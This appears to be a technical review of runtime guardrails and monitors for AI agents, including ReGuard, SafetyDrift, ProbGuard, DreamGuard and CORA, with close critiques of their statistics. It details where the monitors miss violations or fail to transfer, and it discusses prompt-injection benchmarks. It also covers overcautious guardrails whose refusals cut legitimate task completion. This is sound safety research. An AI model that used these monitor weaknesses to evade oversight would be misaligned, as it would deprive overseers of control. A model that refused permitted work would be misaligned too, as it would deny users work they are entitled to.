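The simulated car moves at constant speed past two round obstacles toward a goal at the end of the track. At each step the model reads a description of the scene and chooses a direction. The car cannot brake. For the failure rates in the table, each model steered the whole way. The last two columns describe its judgment of individual actions, and all figures are percentages:

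| Model | Released | Drives that failed | Safe actions rejected | Unsafe actions accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter with true state | – | 13.2 | 0 | 0 |
| ReGuard | – | 18.8 | 1 | 44 |
| GPT-5, minimal thinking | August 2025 | 59.4 | 98 | 8 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | September 2024 | 72.5 | 48 | 42 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | July 2024 | 76.8 | 5 | 95 |

GPT-4o, from May 2024, failed in 68.2 percent of drives. ReGuard came close to the filter that had the true state, which suggests that the text kept most of the information needed for steering. The comparison with the general models is less informative because they had no training on this track and GPT-5 ran at a setting that allows very little reasoning. All of them are also more than a year old, so their results are weak evidence about current models.

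ReGuard is weakest in the last column. Its true-negative rate is only 0.56, which means that it accepted 44 percent of the actions after which its own fallback policy would fail. Pandya and colleagues conclude that it overestimates the fallback policy's ability to recover. A recursion that takes the maximum over learned values can be expected to produce this kind of optimism. The true-negative rates in different rows are not strictly comparable, because whether an action counts as unsafe depends on the fallback policy of the model being tested.

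### Refusing to steer

Pandya and colleagues also used ReGuard as a filter around three other Llama models, without retraining it for each. They compared it with LlamaGuard, a classifier that flags unsafe text but offers no alternative action. To make the comparison fair, they trained a version of LlamaGuard on 200,000 driving examples to predict whether the next action would cause a crash.

LlamaGuard had the lowest failure rate, but only because its refusals ended the simulation before the car crashed. A real car would have kept moving. With LlamaGuard, no more drives reached the goal than without a guardrail. ReGuard had the highest success rate with all three models.

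Adding a good fallback policy to LlamaGuard hardly improved the success rate, even though the policy had failed in only 16.2 percent of drives when it steered from the start. LlamaGuard had learned to detect actions that cause a crash at the next step, and by then it was often too late to turn away. ReGuard trains the monitor and fallback together so that the monitor learns to intervene while the fallback can still avoid the crash.

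In another test, ReGuard could only advise a simulated driver, played by a second language model. Its advice cut the failure rate from 54.7 to 25.4 percent. With a driver who followed only advice that sounded urgent, the rate fell from 67.8 to 57.1 percent. Pandya and colleagues had given ReGuard the correct steering choice, so the test measured only how well its wording persuaded the driver.

### Eight shopping carts

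In the shopping test, the agent could remove up to five items from a cart to bring it under $50. ReGuard succeeded with seven of eight carts. Without any training for the task, GPT-4o also succeeded with seven, and ReGuard's base model succeeded with five.

Eight trials provide little evidence. The exact 95 percent interval for the true success rate runs from about 47 percent to nearly 100 percent with seven successes, and from about 24 to 91 percent with five. A gap of at least two carts would not be surprising even if training had made no difference, since a sign test on the carts where the two models differed gives a p-value of at least 0.5. Showing with 95 percent confidence that a guardrail succeeds at least 95 percent of the time would take 59 random carts without a failure.

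### Adding a calibrated threshold

Pandya and colleagues did no conformal calibration and offer no formal guarantee. They point out that conformal prediction could supply one after training, and cite Lin and Bansal's method of running the fallback policy from sampled states. The driving simulator would allow a version that bounds misses:

1. Fix ReGuard and the agent it will guard.
2. Run the agent in many independent episodes and pick one proposed action at random from each.
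3. Carry out that action in the simulator, let ReGuard's fallback policy steer from there, and record whether the car fails.
4. Sort the safety values of the n actions that led to failure, and take the ⌈(n+1)(1−δ)⌉-th smallest as the new threshold, which an action's value must exceed to pass.

At δ = 0.1, ReGuard would then miss a new exchangeable hazard with probability at most 10 percent, compared with the 44 percent measured at a threshold of zero. It would also reject more than 1 percent of safe actions, but the published rates do not show how many more.

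The stricter filter would cause a policy-induced shift, so the designer should then count the complete system's failures in new episodes. Both steps need a simulator with accurate outcomes, which Pandya and colleagues describe as an open problem for many agent tasks. If a language model replaces the simulator, the guarantee covers only the outcomes the model predicts.

### What an agent can fall back on

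A car can brake, but a software agent has no single equivalent. It may refuse an action, undo it, restore a saved state, delay the action until a final check, or ask a person.

Refusing to act is safer for a software agent than for a driving agent. A shopping agent that never pays cannot exceed a budget, and removals mattered in the simulation only because the agent was going to check out. But refusing halfway through a task can do harm, for instance if the agent cancels a flight and then declines to book the replacement.

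Too many refusals also prevent useful work. In *POLAR*, Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026) tested a guardrail that refuses any change to the data unless it finds a sequence of calls that would undo the change. They ran six models on simulated customer service for an airline, a retailer and a telecom company. The guardrail improved the average task score in only 8 of the 18 pairings of model and company. Four models gained 0.11 to 0.18 points on the airline tasks, but the best model, Qwen3.5-27B, fell from 0.66 to 0.54 on those tasks and from 0.38 to 0.17 on the retail tasks. The score measures completed tasks, so it does not show how much harm the refusals prevented.

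An agent can take an irreversible action and remain in the safe set. Sending a correct invoice can't be undone, but it leads to no failure, so a filter based on the safety value would allow it. Reversibility matters when the agent has made a mistake and the fallback has to repair it.

### Actions that nobody can undo

In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) sorted 536 tools by how an agent could recover from using them. The tools come from 20 servers that follow the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting language models to software.

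| Class | What recovery takes | Tools | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| No effect | Nothing | 333 | Reading from a database |
| Restorable | Writing back the earlier state | 31 | Saving a version of code with Git |
| Compensable | A further action with a known, limited cost | 18 | Creating a database table |
| Hard to recover | A person, an outside process or unlimited effort | 39 | Closing a browser tab |
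| Irreversible | Impossible | 115 | Sending content to outsiders |

Under the draft labels, 115 of the 203 tools that change something (57 percent) are irreversible. Sufi reviewed 148 of the labels with AI assistance: 75 of the new ratings matched the draft, 67 were less reversible and 6 were more reversible. The figures count available tools and don't measure how often agents use them.

Restoring an earlier state exactly requires a full record of that state and the authority to write it back. It also requires that no outsider has seen or acted on the change. An agent can delete a public message, but people who read it may remember it. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) likewise lists emails, money transfers and physical actions as irreversible.

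### Restoring a snapshot

Snapshots work well for files that only the agent uses. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lets an agent return its files and conversation to an earlier checkpoint while keeping a note on the failed attempt. In a test on 82 engineering tasks, an agent using GPT-5.4 that carried on after errors completed 62.2 percent of them. Rewinding did better than carrying on or starting over, while a guardrail that only rejected unsafe actions did markedly worse than carrying on. AgentRewind restores the agent's working folder, but it cannot undo network requests or calls to outside services.

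If other people use the same files, restoring a snapshot can cause harm. In Waghmare and Sufi's tests, restoring a whole file erased a colleague's later edit every time. Merging the versions preserved the colleague's work when the two edits were in different paragraphs, and left the file unchanged when they were on the same line.

A restored agent can also repeat actions that have already taken effect. *ACRFence* (2026) describes an agent that returns to a checkpoint from before a bank transfer. The agent retries the transfer with a new reference number, and the bank accepts a second transfer.

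The same thing can happen without a snapshot if a confirmation gets lost. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested this with two small Llama models from 2024. The agents completed 83.5 percent of tasks under normal conditions. When the confirmation of a completed action went missing, they recovered in 46.7 percent of the cases they could otherwise solve. Simply trying again duplicated the action in 53.3 percent of trials.

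The agent receives the same error whether or not the store has charged the card, so a filter that uses only that error cannot determine whether a retry is safe. One remedy is to attach a unique key to each request so the server can detect repeats. This eliminated duplicates at the three services that supported it, but the duplicate rate across all twelve test tasks was still 45.4 percent.

### Holding an action until the end

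A program can avoid having to undo an action by delaying it. In an example from Mohammadi and colleagues, an agent books a flight, a hotel and a car, then sends a confirmation email. The program makes the reservations immediately because they can be cancelled, sometimes for a fee. It holds the email until the whole booking is final and discards it if the flight reservation fails.

Mohammadi and colleagues compared this with other methods in 500 trials each in which the email should not have gone out:

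| Method | Wrong emails sent |
|---|---|
| No protection | 500 |
| Undo completed steps after a failure | 400 |
| Restore a checkpoint and retry | 200 |
| Hold the email until the end | 0 |
| Hold irreversible actions, but mislabel the email | 300 |

There were no leaks in 500 trials, so the 95 percent interval for the leak rate extends up to 0.74 percent. In the 500 matching trials where the email was correct, every method delivered it, so holding did not block legitimate messages. The last row shows how much the method depends on correct labels, which Waghmare and Sufi's review suggests are hard to get.

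Waiting also lets a guardrail examine the whole task. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that reads logs containing a secret key, summarizes them and posts the summary to a chat channel. Each step looks reasonable, but together they may leak the key. Cordon makes local changes in a separate copy, holds outgoing messages and checks the combined result. It stopped the violation in all 45 test workflows before anything left the system, whereas versions of existing defenses stopped 14.

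Delaying outside actions would also simplify calibration. While they are all on hold, the agent can fall back from any state by discarding them. A filter's miss rate then applies once, at the final check, instead of at every step of a long episode. Delay doesn't work when a task needs an answer from outside before it can continue, such as when an agent has to email a hotel to ask about a room. A task with two irreversible actions is also still at risk, because the second may fail after the first has gone out.

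### Asking a person

Asking a person for approval can prevent harm from actions that the agent can neither undo nor hold until the end of a run, but it takes people's time. Waghmare and Sufi applied an approval rule to 1,209 recorded runs without an attack, all by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from February 2025. The rule requires approval before any action that can't be undone, and before any action that could send data out after the agent has read data. It would have led to an average of about 1.6 approval requests per run, and only 119 of the 770 successful runs would have finished without one.

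Waghmare and Sufi could identify the harmful action in 29 runs with a successful attack. The rule would have required a person's approval before all 29 actions, compared with 18 for a simpler rule that requires approval before every change to data. The rule covers the other 11 only because it treats visiting a web page as a way for data to leak. The recordings cannot show whether a person would have refused the harmful requests or approved them out of habit after many harmless ones.

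## Forecasting violations from tool-call logs: SafetyDrift, ProbGuard and DreamGuard

Records of earlier runs can show which sequences of actions tend to end in a violation, such as reading a confidential file and then emailing a summary of it, whereas an approval rule treats every risky action alike. Three systems learn from these records how such sequences unfold, and intervene when a violation becomes likely. SafetyDrift and ProbGuard reduce each run to a few abstract states and count how often agents move from one state to another. DreamGuard trains a recurrent neural network and sets its alarm thresholds by conformal calibration.

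These forecasts differ from the safety value, which describes what the best possible policy could still avoid. An agent that has read a confidential file is still in the safe set because it can finish without sending anything, but its forecast risk is high if agents in that position usually send the file.

### A chain with two exits

Suppose an agent's logs give these probabilities for its next step:

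| Current state | Stays | Reads sensitive data | Leaks it | Finishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the read | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |
| After the read | 0.5 | – | 0.1 | 0.4 |

This is a Markov chain, so the probabilities for the next step depend only on the current state. The chain is absorbing because every run eventually ends in one of two final states, a leak or a safe finish.

Let b be the probability that the agent eventually leaks the data after reading it. At each step after the read, the agent leaks the data with probability 0.1 or stays in the same state with probability 0.5, so b = 0.1 + 0.5b, which gives b = 0.2. Let a be the probability of an eventual leak before the read. At each step, the agent stays in its starting state with probability 0.6 or reads the data with probability 0.2, so a = 0.6a + 0.2b, which gives a = 0.1.

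For larger chains, let the matrix Q hold the probabilities of moving between working states and R those of moving to final states. With semicolons between rows, the example has

Q = [0.6, 0.2; 0, 0.5] and R = [0, 0.2; 0.1, 0.4],

where the first column of R is a leak and the second is a safe finish. The probabilities of ending in each final state are

B = (I − Q)⁻¹R.

The inverse equals I + Q + Q² + …, so its entries are the expected number of steps spent in each working state. In this example the inverse is [2.5, 1; 0, 2], and multiplying it by the leak column of R gives 0.1 and 0.2 again. For a limited horizon of h steps, the monitor raises the full transition matrix to the power h. The risk of a leak within five steps is 7.4 percent before the read and 19.4 percent after it.

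A monitor can raise many false alarms even when its forecasts are correct. Half of the runs in the example reach the sensitive data, and four-fifths of those end safely. A monitor that intervenes when the risk exceeds 15 percent would stop every leak, but it would also flag 44 percent of the safe runs.

### SafetyDrift: five levels of risk

*SafetyDrift* (Dhodapkar and Pishori, 2026) recorded 357 runs of Claude Sonnet on 40 simulated tasks. The agent's state consists of the most sensitive data it has accessed, the most powerful kind of tool it has used, and whether its actions can be undone. Twelve rules sort the 60 possible states into five levels: safe, mild, elevated, critical and violated. A run is violated when the agent has accessed sensitive data, used the network and done something irreversible.

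The monitor uses a separate chain for each of four task categories. In research and communication tasks, an agent at the mild level had an 85 percent chance of a violation within five steps. In system administration and code debugging, the chance was below 5 percent at every level. Dhodapkar and Pishori call a state with a risk above 85 percent a point of no return, although the agent could still avoid the violation by stopping.

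Their chain has no state for finishing a task. A run that ends safely stops adding transitions to the count, so the chain describes an agent that never stops. It therefore predicts that every agent will eventually commit a violation, even though 171 of the 357 recorded runs ended without one. Dhodapkar and Pishori acknowledge that real agents finish, and rely on five-step forecasts instead. But omitting the finish state can inflate those forecasts too. In the constructed example, removing it and rescaling the other probabilities raises the five-step risk after the read from 19 to 60 percent.

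On 72 test runs, the monitor caught 36 of 38 violations (94.7 percent) and flagged 4 of 34 safe runs (11.8 percent). It gave 3.7 steps of warning on average. Claude Haiku, judging each step separately, caught 52.6 percent of violations and flagged 38.2 percent of safe runs. The monitor's 95 percent intervals are 83 to 99 percent for detection and 5 to 27 percent for false alarms. The intervals describe uncertainty in these test results, and Dhodapkar and Pishori offer no guarantee for later runs.

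A much simpler rule, flagging every communication and data-handling run regardless of the agent's actions, would have done about as well. All 100 communication runs and 80 of the 100 data-handling runs ended in a violation, compared with 6 of the other 157. The rule would therefore catch 180 of the 186 violations (97 percent) and flag 20 of the 171 safe runs (12 percent). This makes the test weak evidence that the transition probabilities add much to knowing the category.

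The violation rules check which tool the agent used but not what it sent, so a summary with the sensitive data properly removed can still count as a leak. Dhodapkar and Pishori note that this may inflate the violation rate for communication tasks.

### When one state hides two situations

The forecast can be wrong if the abstraction merges states with different risks. Suppose the log in the constructed example does not record which files are sensitive, so the two working states look the same. An average run spends 2.5 steps before the read and 1 step after it, and one run in ten leaks. The estimated leak probability is 0.1/3.5, or 2.9 percent per step, and the merged chain forecasts a total risk of 10 percent at every point in the run. The true risk after a read is 20 percent, but a monitor with a threshold of 15 percent would never intervene.

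The merged state breaks the Markov assumption, so more logs would not correct this error. Two agents in the same recorded state have different futures if only one has read the sensitive file.

Dhodapkar and Pishori saw a similar effect in SafetyDrift when they pooled all task categories. The five-step risk was 46.3 percent at the mild level but 29.5 percent at the critical level. Mild states came disproportionately from communication tasks, where every run ended in a violation, while critical states came from all four categories. Fitting a separate chain to each category restored the expected order.

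Using the last two states instead of one raised the accuracy of next-state predictions from 75.3 to 81.6 percent, and a statistical test rejected the Markov assumption that the next state depends only on the current one. But adding the second state did not change the monitor's detection or false-alarm rates. This is consistent with the monitor's performance depending mostly on the task category.

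A better procedure tests the abstraction before using it. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) fits Markov chains with separate end states for success and failure, then checks whether a model in which each step depends only on the previous one describes the runs adequately. On simulated data from seven agent designs, the predicted probability of success within a given number of steps was off by at most 5.3 percentage points. The paper leaves tests on raw logs from standard agent benchmarks to future work.

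### ProbGuard: a guarantee for the estimated risk

*ProbGuard* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025; originally called Pro2Guard) describes each state by a list of yes-or-no conditions. For a household robot that must not leave a stove unattended, the conditions are whether the stove is on, whether the robot is in the kitchen and whether it has been away too long. ProbGuard estimates the transition probabilities between states from recorded runs and intervenes when the probability of staying safe falls below a threshold θ.

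It would be risky to treat a transition as impossible just because it never occurs in the recordings, so ProbGuard adds one imaginary observation to every transition that the rules of the domain allow. If the robot has visited a state ten times and could move from it to any of three states, a move it has never made gets a probability of 1/13 instead of zero.

ProbGuard includes a theorem that, with enough runs, the estimated probability of staying safe is within ε of the true one with confidence 1 − δ. For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, Wang, Wei and colleagues calculate that a basic version, without the imaginary observations, needs 185 to 1,016 runs. They used only 30 runs per scenario in their experiments, and say they did not aim to certify the models. The lowest figure, 185, matches the sampling allowance in the ReCORS theorem, which would allow an error of about 25 percentage points for 30 runs.

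The stronger version of the theorem, which covers the chain as a whole, can require far more data because small errors grow when an agent stays in one state. Suppose that at each step an agent stays with probability 0.998, and leaks or finishes with probability 0.001 each. Its total risk of a leak is 50 percent. If the leak probability is estimated at 0.002 instead, the total becomes 67 percent. In the driving tests, the vehicle stayed in the same state more than 99.9 percent of the time, which made the stronger guarantee impractical. *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* (2026) also addresses estimation error, with monitors that provably converge to an ideal one.

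Estimating the transition probabilities correctly does not fix a poor choice of states. Wang, Wei and colleagues state that their guarantee does not cover errors caused by an inadequate abstraction. The guarantee also does not bound how often the monitor misses violations or raises false alarms. In the constructed chain, the monitor would flag 44 percent of safe runs even if every estimate were exact.

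The tests covered simulated driving and household tasks, not logs from business software. The household agent used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024:

| Intervention | Unsafe runs (%) | Completed tasks (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.6 | 59.4 |
| Stop, θ = 0.5 | 21.4 | 41.1 |
| Stop, θ = 0.9 | 2.6 | 10.4 |
| Warn the agent, θ = 0.9 | 14.1 | 47.7 |

Stopping the agent at the strict threshold prevented most violations but also prevented most of its work. Adding a warning to the agent's prompt preserved more of its usefulness. The warning also causes a policy-induced shift, because none of the agents in the recorded runs received one.

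In the driving tests, a threshold of 0.3 caused no false alarms, and warnings came 0.01 to 15.84 seconds before a violation. At a threshold of 0.5, the false-alarm rate was 75 percent.

### DreamGuard: a learned state for tool calls

*DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) replaces the hand-written states with a latent state. A fixed language model, Qwen3-4B, turns the task, the latest observation and the proposed action into vectors. A recurrent network combines these with its memory of the run and predicts the latent state that would follow the action. Like the latent safety filters for robots, the system judges the predicted result before the agent acts.

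Lin and colleagues first train the network to predict the encoding of the next observation, then train two risk scores on labeled runs. The immediate score estimates whether the proposed action is itself hazardous, and the accumulated score estimates whether the run is approaching a hazard. The training target for the accumulated score is 1 at the hazard and one step before it, 0.51 two steps before, 0.26 three steps before and zero earlier.

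DreamGuard smooths the accumulated score in two ways, with a moving average over the whole run and an average over the last few steps. It then combines both with the immediate score:

S = 1 − (1 − w₁p₁)(1 − w₂p₂)(1 − w₃p₃),

where p₁, p₂ and p₃ are the three scores and w₁, w₂ and w₃ are their weights. With weighted scores of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.3, the combined risk S is 0.61, so several weak signals can add up to an alarm. DreamGuard blocks the action if the immediate score reaches one threshold, and holds it if S reaches another.

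A check took 25 milliseconds on average. The two slowest guardrails in the comparison, which use a language model to reason about each step, took between 5 and 19 seconds.

In one example run, an agent had to update a software package with a security flaw. It read a vulnerability report, searched the code and then requested a page from PyPI, a public index of Python packages. The combined score was 0.34 after the report, fell to 0.007 just before the web request and jumped to 0.92 at the request, which DreamGuard held. The alarm came only at the action labeled hazardous, although Lin and colleagues present the run as a case of accumulating risk. It is also doubtful that visiting a public package page leaks anything.

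### Setting the thresholds from safe runs

Lin and colleagues set the hold threshold with split conformal prediction. For each of n safe calibration runs, they take the highest value that S reaches at any step. They sort these values and choose the one at rank

k = min{ ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉, n }.

Apart from the cap at n, this is the usual conformal rank, so the probability that a new exchangeable safe run triggers a hold at any step is at most α. The block threshold comes from the highest immediate scores in the same way, with a smaller α. A safe run can trigger either threshold, so the probability of any false alarm is at most the sum of the two levels.

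The procedure also avoids one form of policy-induced shift. DreamGuard ends the run at its first alarm, so until then the agent behaves as it would without a guardrail.

Capping the rank at n matters only if α is below 1/(n+1). In that case, the usual conformal rule would set an infinite threshold and never raise an alarm. The capped rule uses the largest calibration score, which limits the false alarm rate to 1/(n+1) instead of α. With 30 safe runs and a 1 percent target, the guarantee is 3.2 percent. The cap is more likely to affect the block threshold, which has a stricter target. It has no effect for any n on the hold threshold at α = 0.6, the only level that Lin and colleagues report.

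A more important problem is that the calibration runs were also used to choose the weights in S, so the conformal guarantee no longer holds exactly, even for new runs from SafetyDrift.

### The same thresholds in other software

Lin and colleagues trained and calibrated DreamGuard on SafetyDrift, then applied the same thresholds to three other benchmarks. AgentDojo tests agents against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in the data that the agent reads. Agent Security Bench (ASB) covers direct and indirect attacks, and ASSE-Security adds data leaks and credential abuse. These were the results:

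| Benchmark | Unsafe runs caught (%) | Safe runs flagged (%) | Probable count of safe runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafetyDrift | 96.3 | 3.7 | 1 of 27 |
| AgentDojo | 76.9 | 29.4 | 75 of 255 |
| ASB | 74.2 | 13.6 | 35 of 257 |
| ASSE-Security | 77.2 | 9.8 | 33 of 338 |

The paper does not give the sizes of its test sets. The counts in the last column fit the percentages it reports for seven guardrails, though the ASB count is the least certain. The SafetyDrift figures also suggest that there were 27 unsafe runs and that DreamGuard missed one of them.

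One false alarm in 27 runs on SafetyDrift is compatible with a true rate of up to 19 percent. The higher rates on ASB and ASSE-Security could therefore be due to chance, but the rate on AgentDojo is too high for that. Lin and colleagues do not report the target level or the number of calibration runs for this test, so readers cannot tell which of the four rates exceeded the target.

AgentDojo's safe runs may be unusually hard to recognize because they can contain attack text. *Agent Safety From Within* (2026) explains that a run counts as safe if the agent reads the injected instructions and ignores them. *ToolSafe* (2026) found that several guardrails reacted to such text alone. On its AgentDojo data, GPT-4o recognized every unsafe step but classified only 56 percent of all steps correctly. Reacting to attack text could also explain DreamGuard's false alarms, though Lin and colleagues did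 not test this.

The calibration data also contain no safe communication runs, because every communication run in SafetyDrift ended in a violation. The threshold therefore cannot reflect how DreamGuard scores an agent that handles a communication task properly. About 88 percent of the safe runs come from system administration and debugging.

The agents changed along with the software. SafetyDrift used Claude Sonnet. DreamGuard's AgentDojo and ASB runs derive from *ToolSafe*, which used GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and a Qwen3 model. *AgentAuditor* (2025), the source of ASSE-Security, produced its 817 runs with Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The test cannot show how much of the change in error rates came from the agents, the tools or the attacks.

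The strongest evidence that the calibration does not transfer comes from seven simplified versions of DreamGuard. Lin and colleagues calibrated each with the same procedure and tested it on ASSE-Security. The share of safe runs flagged ranged from 2.4 percent for a version without the second training stage to 92.0 percent for one without the first. A threshold that limits false alarms on one kind of software can fail to limit them on another.

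A high false-alarm rate matters most when violations are rare. If 1 percent of an agent's runs are unsafe, about one alarm in five would be real at the rates measured on SafetyDrift. At the AgentDojo rates, about one in 39 would be real, and an operator might soon start dismissing alarms.

Lin and colleagues also tested DreamGuard on a live GPT-5.1 agent in 100 cases from ASSE-Security, with simulated tools. With DreamGuard, the agent handled 35 of 48 unsafe cases safely, compared with 9 without a guardrail, and completed 47 of 52 harmless tasks, compared with 49. The next-best guardrail handled 32 unsafe cases safely and also completed 47 harmless tasks, so the evidence for ranking DreamGuard above it is thin. The hold threshold used α = 0.6, which would permit holds in 60 percent of safe runs, so the conformal guarantee does not explain why DreamGuard blocked so few harmless tasks.

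### What it would take to limit misses

DreamGuard's calibration uses only safe runs, so even under ideal conditions it limits false alarms but gives no bound on misses. On the three other benchmarks, DreamGuard missed 23 to 26 percent of unsafe runs. The true protection may be lower, because a run counts as caught if an alarm occurs at any point in it, even after the harm. On ASSE-Security, DreamGuard flagged 77.2 percent of unsafe runs, but only 34.8 percent before the first hazardous step. Alarms at that step are also in time, because the check precedes the action, but the paper does not report them separately from later alarms.

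Calibrating on recorded hazards, as in the maze, could limit how often an unsafe run gets no timely alarm. Engineers would take the highest value of S in each unsafe run up to and including its first hazardous action. They would exclude runs used for training or for choosing the weights. SafetyDrift's 186 violations could supply the 9 runs needed for a limit of 10 percent and perhaps the 99 needed for 1 percent, depending on how many go into training.

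Engineers would have to collect new violations for new software, preferably in a simulator. Lin and colleagues suggest recalibrating with data from the new setting. On AgentDojo, however, DreamGuard already flagged 29 percent of safe runs while missing 23 percent of unsafe ones. Changing the threshold on the same scores could not reduce both false alarms and misses, so reducing both would require a better score. General remedies for distribution shift, such as reweighting the old data, would not help with tools and attacks that never appeared in the old runs.

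A new agent model also requires new calibration runs, even if the software stays the same. Dhodapkar and Pishori repeated 19 of their runs with Claude Haiku and found similar violation rates in each category. But 19 runs are too few to establish that the rates match, and both models come from the same company. If the tools are simulated, engineers can rerun the calibration tasks after each model change without risking real data.

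## Calibrated permission to act on a phone: CORA

An agent that operates a phone proposes one tap, swipe or line of text at a time, and a single tap can send money or publish a private photo. SafetyDrift and DreamGuard try to predict where a run is heading. CORA, which appeared in April 2026, instead scores the risk of the proposed action on the current screen and calibrates the highest score at which the agent may act without help. It needs no world model or reachable set, but it cannot determine whether the agent will still have a safe option after the action. ToolChain-CRC (June 2026) and G-CARB (October 2026) apply the same kind of calibration to whole runs.

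Calibrated requests for help began with robots. In *Robots That Ask For Help*, Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023) had a language model list possible next steps and used a conformal threshold to remove the improbable ones. With their method, KnowNo, the robot acts if one option remains and asks a person if several do. KnowNo needed 10 to 24 percent less help than the alternatives. For longer tasks, Ren and colleagues scored each calibration task by its least confident correct step, so the guarantee covers the whole task.

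### Conformal risk control

KnowNo limits how often the correct step is missing from the list. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, extended conformal prediction to the average of any bounded loss that never falls as a setting becomes more permissive. Let L_i(τ) be the loss on calibration case i at setting τ, and let B be the largest possible loss. The designer chooses the most permissive τ for which

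(L_1(τ) + L_2(τ) + … + L_n(τ) + B) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

If the new case is exchangeable with the calibration cases, its expected loss is at most α.

B, the largest possible loss, stands in for the new case's unknown loss. If the average is within α with B included, the true average over all n + 1 cases is also within α. Because the cases are exchangeable, the new case is equally likely to be any of them. The chosen τ depends on which case is new, but it is never more permissive than the τ that all n + 1 cases would give, so the bound holds.

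When the loss is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, this rule gives the same threshold as split conformal prediction. With 99 cases and α = 0.05, it permits up to four calibration errors, since (4 + 1)/100 = 0.05. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that without the condition on the loss, the expected loss can come arbitrarily close to B, whatever the target.

### A risk score for every tap

Feng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *CORA*, placed this rule between a phone and AutoGLM, an open agent model with nine billion parameters. Each proposed action goes through three steps:

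1. A model called the Guardian reads the user's goal, the screen, the recent history and the proposed action, and returns a risk score between 0 and 1.
2. If the score is at most τ, the phone carries out the action.
3. Otherwise a second model, the Diagnostician, writes a short diagnosis and chooses whether to ask the user to confirm, make the agent reflect, or abort.

The loss is 1 if an action is harmful and its score is at most τ, and 0 otherwise. Raising τ can only increase the number of harmful actions executed, so the loss satisfies the condition. With 1,075 calibration actions and a budget of 5 percent, the rule allows at most 52 harmful actions to pass.

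Both models receive the user's original goal in a separate field and treat text on the screen as evidence, never as an instruction. Feng and colleagues call this Goal-Lock. At a fixed τ of 0.7, it reduced harmful executions from 5.58 to 1.30 percent of all actions.

In a test on 1,075 held-out actions, the calibrated τ was 0.952. The Guardian passed 90 percent of the actions, and the harmful actions it passed made up 2.4 percent of the total, well within the budget. With the Diagnostician added, the phone executed 93.3 percent of the actions, and harmful executions rose to 5.67 percent, above the budget. If both tests used the same actions, as their descriptions suggest, the Diagnostician released 36 actions that the Guardian had stopped, and 35 of them were harmful.

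The conformal bound covers only the Guardian's decision. A designer could instead calibrate the two models together, counting an action as executed if either one releases it. The resulting loss is still monotone as long as the Diagnostician's verdict does not depend on τ. In the tests, the pair stayed within the budget at fixed thresholds up to 0.8.

### What a 1 percent budget limits

Feng and colleagues write that a budget of 1 percent keeps the harmful share of autonomous actions to 1 percent on average. Their theorem instead bounds the probability that a proposed action is harmful and the phone executes it. If the phone executes 20 of every 100 proposed actions and one of those 20 is harmful, that probability is 1 percent, but 5 percent of the executed actions are harmful.

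The joint rate also depends on how often the agent proposes something harmful. If only 3 percent of proposals are harmful, a filter that executes everything satisfies a 5 percent budget.

Limiting the harmful share of executed actions requires a different loss, which is 1 − α for an executed harmful action, −α for an executed harmless one, and zero for a blocked one. The expected loss is zero or less exactly when at most a fraction α of executed actions are harmful. In the example with α = 0.05, one harmful and 19 harmless executed actions have a total loss of 0.95 − 19 × 0.05 = 0.

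This loss falls whenever a more permissive threshold admits a harmless action, so the original theorem does not apply. Angelopoulos and colleagues suggest replacing a non-monotone loss at each threshold with its largest value at any stricter one. Here, harmless actions would then no longer lower the loss, and a single harmful execution would exceed the limit. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) instead requires the calibration rule to be stable, meaning roughly that adding one case hardly changes the result.

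Neither kind of limit closely constrains the risk of harm over a whole task. With a 1 percent chance of harm at each of 50 independent steps, the chance of at least one harmful action is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39 percent. Steps in a real task are not independent, and the same rate per step can lead to harm in anywhere from 1 to 50 percent of 50-step tasks, depending on how the harms cluster.

Dependence between steps also weakens the calibration. Feng and colleagues put all actions from a task in the same data split, so the test set contains no near-copies of calibration actions. But actions from one task are more alike than actions from different tasks, and an action from a new task is not exchangeable with them. Drawing one random action from each task would fix this but make the calibration set smaller.

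### What the phone benchmarks measured

Feng and colleagues built Phone-Harm, a benchmark of 150 harmful tasks in 29 apps. In a third of the tasks the user asks for something harmful, in another third the screen shows malicious text, and in the rest the agent is prone to a harmful mistake. The table gives percentages for some of the systems they compared. The last column is the first divided by the second.

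| System | Harm rate | "Goal achievement" | Harmful share of executed actions, as reported | Harmful share, calculated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 0.40 | 37.5 | 0.34 | 1.1 |
| AutoGLM, no filter | 3.58 | 44.4 | 6.42 | 8.1 |
| AutoGLM with keyword rules | 24.37 | 47.5 | 22.59 | 51.3 |
| AutoGLM with a general model as critic | 4.30 | 46.5 | 7.97 | 9.3 |
| CORA | 4.37 | 79.8 | 5.34 | 5.5 |

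The paper's appendix defines "goal achievement" as the share of actions that the phone executes, so the rise from 44.4 to 79.8 percent does not mean that CORA completed more tasks. Under the appendix's definitions, the last two columns should agree, but they are close only for CORA. For GPT-5 mini and the keyword rules, the reported share is lower than the harm rate, which is impossible under those definitions. Some of the figures must therefore come from different sets of actions or from other definitions.

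CORA's harm rate is slightly higher than that of AutoGLM without a filter, which already met a 5 percent budget. A filter that only blocks actions cannot add harm to a given set of proposals, so the two runs must have differed in some other way. The agent may have kept acting after a reflection when it would otherwise have stopped. CORA still appears to have executed many more actions, with a smaller share of them harmful, but the inconsistencies in the figures make the size of that advantage uncertain.

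The conformal guarantee does not apply to Phone-Harm, because people wrote its tasks separately from the automated process that produced the calibration data. CORA can reweight its calibration data to match the apps in use, but Feng and colleagues do not claim that this restores the exact guarantee.

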